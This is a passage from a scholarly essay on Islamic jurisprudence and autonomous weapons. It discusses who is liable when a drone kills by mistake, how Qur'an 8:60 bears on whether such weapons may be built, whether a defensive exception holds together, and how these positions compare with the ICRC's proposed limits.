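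The remaining case concerns a Muslim whom the enemy has forced to come along. If a soldier knows this and deliberately kills him, strict analogy would require the soldier's own death in retaliation. The jurists departed from the analogy (a method called *istihsan*) and made the soldier pay diya out of his own property instead.

Majid objects that a robot has no aqila and cannot fast, and he concludes that using robots in war would obstruct these rules.

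A drone has no aqila, but neither does an arrow. Al-Shaybani asked who had shot the arrow, and a modern jurist can ask who launched the drone. The bowstring case counts against Majid's argument and against Muhammad and Rahmani's premise 3. The archer did not intend to hit the victim, and he lost control of the arrow when his equipment failed, yet he still owed expiation (kaffara) and his aqila still had to pay the diya. If a drone's software fails and it kills the wrong man, the obvious parallel is that the person who launched it owes the kaffara and that person's aqila pays the diya.

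The victims in all three cases are Muslims, and it is not clear that enemy civilians had the same protection. Al-Shaybani's siege ruling imposes nothing for the protected people who die. The victims' religion cannot be the only reason, because he also imposes nothing for the deaths of Muslim children used as shields. The bowstring case seems to differ because the bow snapped by accident, whereas deaths in a siege or among human shields are a foreseen result of an attack that the law permits.

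Majid quotes no ruling on a soldier who kills an enemy farmer or child by mistake outside a siege, so his cases do not show that the soldier owed anything. Qur'an 4:92 does require both diya and kaffara when the victim belongs to a people who have a treaty with the Muslims. A modern jurist might extend this to the civilians of any state that has joined the Geneva Conventions, but that would be new ijtihad.

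### The weapon as a tool

Saputra and Daipon also start from the machine's lack of legal capacity but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They hold that human beings bear all the responsibility, because blaming the machine would be like blaming a rock or the wind.

Saputra and Daipon support this with two analogies. A man who sets a trap is liable if it kills someone, even if the death comes later. The owner of a trained animal is liable if it kills unlawfully and he did not train or control it properly. Both are liable although neither chose the victim. Saputra and Daipon cite no jurist for either ruling, but two of the Fiqh Academy papers make a similar argument from riding animals, where the rider answers for the damage his animal does.

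These analogies rest on a distinction between direct causation (*mubashara*), where a person's own act does the harm, and indirect causation (*tasabbub*), where the act makes the harm possible but something else brings it about. The archer causes harm directly and the trap-setter indirectly. Under a Hanafi maxim that the Ottoman civil code later adopted, a person who causes harm directly is liable even without fault, but one who causes it indirectly is liable only if he did something wrong.

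Saputra and Daipon hold a person liable for harm he caused indirectly if he could have foreseen it. If a developer knew that a targeting system could mistake civilians for fighters, leaving out safeguards could amount to negligence. If someone used the system even though harm was likely, Saputra and Daipon would consider treating the killing as quasi-intentional (*shibh 'amd*), a category between murder and accident that they equate with reckless disregard.

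An arrow also lacks legal capacity, and nobody thinks arrows are unlawful. The main difficulty for prohibitionists is therefore to explain what changes when the weapon selects the target. Muhammad and Rahmani answer that a bullet in flight and a boulder rolling down a mountain are also beyond human reach, but neither makes decisions, whereas an autonomous weapon assesses its surroundings and chooses a target and a course of action.

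This is hard to reconcile with their argument from capacity, in which they write that the machine cannot choose to act or refrain of its own accord. If it cannot choose, it is more like the boulder than they allow, and whoever set it in motion is answerable. If it does choose, in a sense strong enough to relieve the humans of responsibility, it begins to look like the moral agent they say it can never be.

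They could reply that by "decide" they mean only that the sensors and software determine who dies, so no person does. This is true, and it distinguishes these weapons from the bullet. But the trap-setter and the owner of the animal do not determine who dies either. Machine selection changes how a human being causes the death, perhaps by moving the commander from the archer's position to the trap-setter's. This makes liability harder to establish, because someone has to show fault, but does not abolish it.

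Saputra and Daipon call the weapon a tool, but concede that a system which interprets its surroundings and makes decisions blurs the line between instrument and actor, and that it may learn behaviour nobody programmed. Other jurists are divided on how to deal with this. Some of the Fiqh Academy papers treat the machine as a mere technical cause and the human as the direct one, which would make the human liable even without fault. Ashaari and colleagues think autonomy is blurring the distinction, and suggest also considering who controlled the system, who could foresee the risk and who benefited.

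In *Robot Crime and Its Provisions in Islamic Jurisprudence*, Meshaal (2024) of al-Azhar University classes robots that follow a fixed program as things, so liability falls on the owner, the maker, the programmer or whoever else caused the harm. Robots that make their own decisions are harder to classify. Meshaal considers two classical models for robot crime: the rules on harm by animals, if robots are things, and the rules on crimes by slaves, if they are more like persons.

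Majid raises one possible precedent for weapons that act without people. In sura 105 of the Qur'an, flocks of birds destroy Abraha's army by dropping stones on it. He leaves the argument unanswered, but it is weak because God sent the birds, while the rules of war bind human beings.

### A farmer killed by mistake

Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) gives the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 as examples of loitering munitions. Suppose a commander launches one over farmland near the front, set to attack people carrying rifles. It detects a farmer with a hoe on his shoulder and kills him.

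Nobody aimed at the farmer, so the commander's position depends on how a jurist classifies the launch. If a soldier had shot the farmer through a rifle sight, the nearest precedent would be al-Sarakhsi's ruling on mistaken identity. If the commander is a direct cause, he is treated like the archer, so he owes kaffara and his aqila pays the diya, whether or not he was careless. Majid describes the aqila as a person's relatives or the people who share his work, and Hanafi jurists counted soldiers on the same pay register as one another's aqila. A modern officer's aqila would most obviously be the army.

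If the commander is an indirect cause, he is liable only if he was at fault. If he knew that farmers would be working in those fields, or that the weapon had mistaken tools for rifles in tests, he could foresee the death, and if it was likely, the killing might count as quasi-intentional. But if he had good reason to believe that the fields were empty and the weapon reliable, he would owe nothing. Muhammad and Rahmani's gap arises only in this last case, when the commander is classified as an indirect cause and neither he nor anyone else was at fault.

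The programmer is an indirect cause on either view. The Fiqh Academy papers on liability generally assign harm from technical defects to the maker and harm from careless use to the user. If the company knew that its software confused hoes with rifles and kept quiet, it is liable, but if it warned against using the weapon near farms and the commander ignored the warning, the commander is liable. Both may be at fault, and for such cases one of the papers proposes a layered responsibility shared by creators, owners, users and developers.

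Saputra and Daipon also hold the political authorities who approved the weapon responsible, to a degree that depends on what they knew and how close they were to the outcome. International law covers the responsibility of the state itself. Mako thinks it is difficult to attribute a weapon's unpredictable behaviour to a state, but the difficulty seems overstated when a state's officer launched the weapon in the course of his duties. Mako's practical worries are more serious. State immunity often blocks victims' claims, and the evidence they need, such as the system's design and training data, may be secret.

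Command responsibility fits the case less well than the rules on diya do. Muhammad and Rahmani doubt that a machine can be a subordinate at all. They also argue that the commander's knowledge is hard to prove when the weapon is unpredictable, and that blame is hard to assign because of the number of people involved. Mako agrees that the doctrine was designed for human hierarchies, but thinks it could still apply to a commander who deploys a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects in its targeting. Muhammad and Rahmani mention a similar proposal by the legal scholar Peter Margulies to hold the person who launches the weapon responsible. They object that powerful states would resist it, which is probably true but does not show that this person is not responsible.

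Much of the accountability gap in international criminal law comes from the need to prove a guilty mind. Diya for an accidental killing requires no such proof, so it could apply to a commander whom a war crimes court would have to acquit. If the farmer is a Muslim, classical law may therefore leave a smaller gap than international criminal law does. If he is a non-Muslim on the enemy's side, none of the rulings that Majid quotes gives his family anything, whatever weapon killed him.

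## Whether autonomous weapons may be built, or used only in defence

The rules on killing and compensation apply once an army has a weapon. A government must first decide whether to build it, and the most relevant Qur'anic verse seems to favour arming. In 8:60, God commands Muslims to prepare "whatever you are able of power and of steeds of war" against their enemies, to frighten them.

### The command to prepare power

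The Prophet explained "power" (*quwwa*) as *ramy*, which means shooting or throwing. Most commentators think he was giving an example. On their reading, archery was the most complete form of military strength in his day, so the command covers whatever weapons are effective in a later age. Al-Razi cites scholars who applied the word to everything that gives strength in war. Among the modern commentators whom Muhammad and Rahmani quote, Muhammad Shafi included bombs, tanks and submarines, and his son Taqi Usmani includes all the most modern weapons and even economic development.

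Other commentators read the word *min* ("of") as partitive, so that the command is to prepare some power, not every kind of it. The grammar allows either reading. The Egyptian commentator Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi adopted the partitive reading, under which Muslims fulfil their duty if they have some of the modern weapons of their time, enough to pressure an enemy and avert a war.

Suppose a country's neighbours deploy swarms of drones that choose their own targets. On the majority reading, the country must try to match them if it can, since the command requires only what it is able to do. On the partitive reading, it may rely on crewed aircraft and ordinary air defences as long as these still deter the neighbours.

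Neither reading settles whether any weapon is forbidden because, as Muhammad and Rahmani point out, the commentators were discussing which weapons Muslims are obliged to make. Other weapons might be permitted but not required, or forbidden. Muhammad and Rahmani find no explicit answer in the classical texts and leave the matter to ijtihad.

They do report that some scholars think making autonomous weapons becomes a collective duty once such weapons are widespread. A collective duty falls on the whole community, and those who perform it discharge it for the rest. They name nobody who has said this about autonomous weapons in particular, so it is probably an inference from the majority reading. Yet they end by asking the UN and the ICRC to persuade every capable country not to build autonomous weapons or, failing that, to keep the choice of target under human control. The two positions are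 compatible if the duty arises only because other countries have the weapons, since a general agreement not to build them would then remove the reason for the duty.

### Why the Prophet did not mention the mangonel

Majid prefers the majority reading but still concludes that Muslims are not permitted to make autonomous weapons. He reaches this conclusion by asking why the Prophet chose archery if he meant to name the greatest power of his age, when the mangonel he had set up at Ta'if was deadlier.

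Majid answers that Muslims could use a mangonel only in special situations. He infers that the command in 8:60 applies first to weapons an army can use in any war, and only secondarily to weapons with restricted uses. In his view, it does not cover weapons that nobody may use in any war, and he counts autonomous weapons among these.

This is ingenious, but there are simpler solutions. *Ramy* can mean throwing, so the Prophet's explanation may have covered the mangonel. Majid thinks archery is the more natural meaning, because related reports praise making and shooting arrows. But even if the Prophet meant archery, he may have mentioned it only because he wanted ordinary Muslims to practise it.

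Majid's conclusion would not follow even if he had solved the puzzle correctly. A weapon is not forbidden just because God has not commanded Muslims to make it. He also needs the premise that Muslims may not make what they may never use. To support it, he quotes the Egyptian preacher al-Sha'rawi, who taught that God wants Muslims to be strong to prevent war, not to commit aggression. This teaching limits the purposes for which a state may arm, but a state can build an autonomous weapon for a peaceful purpose.

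The claim that nobody may use these weapons in any war is also doubtful. If a warship's gun may lawfully shoot down missiles over open sea, it has a restricted use, as the mangonel did. Quran 8:60 would then cover it in the secondary way under Majid's own classification.

IHL also connects making a weapon with using it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Muhammad and Rahmani regard review before development as a duty under customary law too, which would extend it to states outside the Protocol, such as Pakistan and Iran. Such a review covers one weapon at a time, which seems better than a single verdict on everything from a ship's gun to a swarm of drones.

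### The Iranian argument against production

Khalife and Esma'iltabar give the fullest case against production, drawing on the Qur'an, the reports and reason.

They begin with Qur'an 2:190, which bans transgression in war. They answer the objection that this verse restricts only the use of weapons by arguing that a weapon Muslims may never use neither deters anyone nor does Muslims any good, so making it wastes their wealth. They also cite 2:205, which condemns a man who spreads corruption in the land and destroys crops and offspring. In their view, weapons that destroy widely and escape human control do the same. They extend the prohibition to production because nobody can spread weapons without first making them.

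Of the reports Khalife and Esma'iltabar cite, the best precedent is one from Ali in which the Prophet forbade putting poison in the lands of the polytheists. It bans a kind of weapon, whereas most of the other precedents only restrict how soldiers fight. The Shia jurist al-Najafi explained that poison would kill women, children, the old and any Muslims living there. Khalife and Esma'iltabar think autonomous weapons would kill such people too, so they extend the ban to these weapons.

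Al-Shaybani let besiegers poison an enemy's water, so a Hanafi jurist would probably reject the ban on poison as a precedent. The precedent also causes some difficulty within Shia law. Khalife and Esma'iltabar quote al-Tusi, an eleventh-century authority, who allowed Muslims to fight unbelievers by every means except poison, so they have to show that an autonomous weapon is more like poison than like the weapons he permitted. Poison in a town's well harms anyone who drinks from it. A drone that attacks anyone carrying a long metal object is perhaps comparable, but a munition that responds only to military radars is not.

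Their argument from reason runs as follows:

1. Whatever reason judges to be wrong, religious law forbids.
2. Reason judges injustice to be wrong.
3. Spreading autonomous weapons is unjust, because these weapons can neither tell fighters from civilians nor keep harm in proportion.
4. So religious law forbids spreading them.

Khalife and Esma'iltabar acknowledge that some Shia scholars rejected premise 1. Scholars who accept it apply it only to judgements that all rational people share, and many governments evidently don't share this judgement, since they buy such weapons. Khalife and Esma'iltabar could answer that governments buy them out of self-interest and not because they find them rationally acceptable. But Khalife and Esma'iltabar assert that premise 3 holds for the whole class of weapons without giving evidence about any particular one.

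They also reply to those who cite 8:60 in favour of these weapons as a deterrent. They concede that the verse, taken alone, would permit a state to make any weapon it could, but argue that jurists must read it together with the verses against corruption, such as 2:205 and 2:11. On their reading, these verses narrow the general command, so Muslims may arm only up to the point where arming becomes corruption.

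They also object, as a matter of legal method, that a general text cannot prove that it applies to a case whose lawfulness is in doubt. If a father tells his daughter to bring home all the food she can, he has not permitted her to steal it. Similarly, a jurist must show from other evidence that autonomous weapons are lawful before citing 8:60 as permitting or requiring them.

The objection about method seems correct, so 8:60 is not enough to justify building these weapons. But the objection does not show that building them is forbidden, and many jurists presume that a thing is permitted until someone proves otherwise. The prohibition therefore depends on whether building autonomous weapons is corruption. That is plausible for weapons that would kill indiscriminately in towns, but much less plausible for a gun that destroys incoming missiles and so might save the crops and offspring that 2:205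 mentions.

### Weapons to make but never use

Jurists discussing weapons of mass destruction have already considered whether Muslims may make a weapon that they may not use. The best-known position is that of Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian jurist who died in 2022. Muhammad and Rahmani report in one place that he allowed Muslims to develop such weapons, and in another that he thought it essential for them to make every kind, including nuclear and biological ones. Both times, they report that he prohibited using these weapons because they cannot be used in a way that distinguishes combatants from civilians. If Muslims may make a nuclear bomb that they may not use, it is hard to see why they may not make an autonomous drone.

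Khalife and Esma'iltabar would say that they may make neither. Their point about waste comes from a book on nuclear weapons in Islamic law by the Iranian jurist Abolqasem Alidoust. They also quote a message in which Ali Khamenei, as Iran's Supreme Leader, said that the security governments seek through the threat of mutual destruction is false.

Khalife and Esma'iltabar's criticism of al-Qaradawi's position has some force, though they go too far when they deny any deterrent effect. If a government announces that its religion forbids it ever to use nuclear weapons, the weapons deter only enemies who doubt the announcement. Such doubts are reasonable, because governments change and people break rules in desperate wars. But it is still odd for a government to carry out one religious duty by relying on its enemies' suspicion that it will violate another.

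Al Salahin avoids this difficulty by allowing an Islamic state to use weapons of mass destruction if the enemy has used them or is very likely about to. An enemy can believe a threat to use them on those terms. He bases this rule on equal treatment, and makes production depend on the state's interest, necessity and the circumstances. But he permits what al-Qaradawi forbids, and he appears to assume that the destruction would not extend to non-fighters, which is not credible for a nuclear attack on a city.

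Treaties restrict al-Qaradawi's position further. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits making or keeping biological weapons, and Pakistan, Iran and Indonesia have joined it. If Muslims have a religious duty to keep agreements, these three states may not make biological weapons, whatever Qur'an 8:60 would otherwise require. No treaty prohibits making or keeping autonomous weapons as a class. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 does ban producing anti-personnel mines, which are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. Indonesia is a party to it, but Pakistan and Iran are not.

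Autonomous weapons that nobody is allowed to use seem to deter less well than nuclear weapons under the same ban. A single nuclear strike would be so terrible that even a small chance of one may restrain an enemy. Attack drones work more like tanks, which deter an enemy because it expects to face them in battle, and a small chance of facing them would not deter it much.

The objection about waste is weaker too. Engineers can often design the same drone to wait for a person's approval before each strike, so a state that built it and forbade the autonomous mode would still have a useful weapon. If defensive use is lawful, as Muhammad and Rahmani hold, autonomous air defences can also deter an enemy by making an attack likely to fail, so the state doesn't need to threaten anything unlawful.

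### Is the defensive exception consistent?

Muhammad and Rahmani make an exception for weapons that only protect people and installations, including military ones. They state it in their discussion of IHL and offer no argument for it from Islamic law. Such an argument would be hard to make, because their objections to weapons that attack also apply to weapons that defend. A machine that guards a base has no more legal capacity than one that attacks a base, and it also cannot form an intention to draw near to God.

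A gun on the perimeter of an airbase that fires at anyone who crosses a line at night could kill a shepherd. If nobody is accountable because the machine lacks capacity, his death is as unlawful as one caused by an autonomous weapon used in attack. If the officer who switched on the gun is accountable, so is an officer who launches an attack drone. Muhammad and Rahmani therefore have to give up either the exception for defensive use or the argument from capacity.

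Limiting autonomous weapons to defence depends on separating defensive from offensive attacks, which IHL does not do. Article 49 of Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or ...". An autonomous gun that defends a position by firing at an enemy patrol is therefore carrying out an attack, and the rules on distinction and proportionality apply in full.

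A jurist might instead appeal to the right to repel an assailant, which classical law gives to anyone under attack. That right would explain why a soldier may fire at raiders who come over the fence. It doesn't obviously apply in the shepherd's case, because it belongs to a person facing a threat, and the shepherd was not threatening anyone.

The exception makes more sense if it rests on distinction. The area around a base is small and familiar, soldiers can fence it and put up warnings, and civilians have little reason to enter. A weapon there is less likely to kill the wrong person than one roaming over a city. But then the exception should depend on the risk to civilians, and whether a weapon is defensive is only a rough guide to that risk. A gun guarding a police station in a crowded market is dangerous to civilians even though it is defensive. Hardly any civilians are at risk from a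 torpedo that hunts warships in mid-ocean, which is an offensive weapon.

Autonomous weapons are easiest to justify as a defence against missiles. A missile has no rights, and shooting one down normally kills nobody, so there is no death for anyone to answer for, although debris may still hurt people below.

The story of the birds that destroyed Abraha's army, which Majid raises as a possible argument for permitting autonomous weapons, also fits defence better than attack. According to the traditional account, Abraha was marching on Mecca to destroy the Kaaba. If jurists could draw a rule from a miracle at all, it would concern protecting a sanctuary. That rule would also contradict Majid's own verdict that nobody may use such weapons in any war.

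### The limits the ICRC proposes

Muslim jurists have compared Islamic law with IHL on new weapons since at least 2020, when Qasim al-Falih published *Using weapons based on new technologies* in the journal of Umm al-Qura University in Mecca. The ICRC's treaty proposals offer another comparison, because they show how a line could be drawn somewhere other than between attack and defence.

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It proposes that states restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, and use them only where no civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

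Muhammad and Rahmani's exception would allow the gun at the airbase, but the ICRC would prohibit it even in defence because it targets people. Muhammad and Rahmani forbid a munition sent to find and destroy enemy radars in an empty desert because it is an attack, while the ICRC would allow it if the user kept within the limits. Both would allow a ship's gun that fires at missiles, though Majid would forbid all three weapons.

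Saputra and Daipon do not draw the line at defence either, and their position leaves room for restrictions like the ICRC's.

A jurist could reach much of the ICRC's position from siyar. The ban on killing people who do not fight supports keeping these weapons away from civilians, and a commander cannot sincerely intend to strike only fighters with a weapon whose behaviour he cannot predict. The ICRC's prohibition on using these weapons to target people is harder to derive, at least where only enemy soldiers are present, because the classical rules allow Muslims to kill them. Muhammad and Rahmani quote a hadith that might help, in which the Prophet forbade Muslims to point a weapon at a fellow Muslim, in case Satan made it slip from the hand. They apply it only to private arms. Autonomous weapons may also strike someone their user did not mean to hit, but a jurist would have to extend the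 rule from fellow Muslims to enemies in war.
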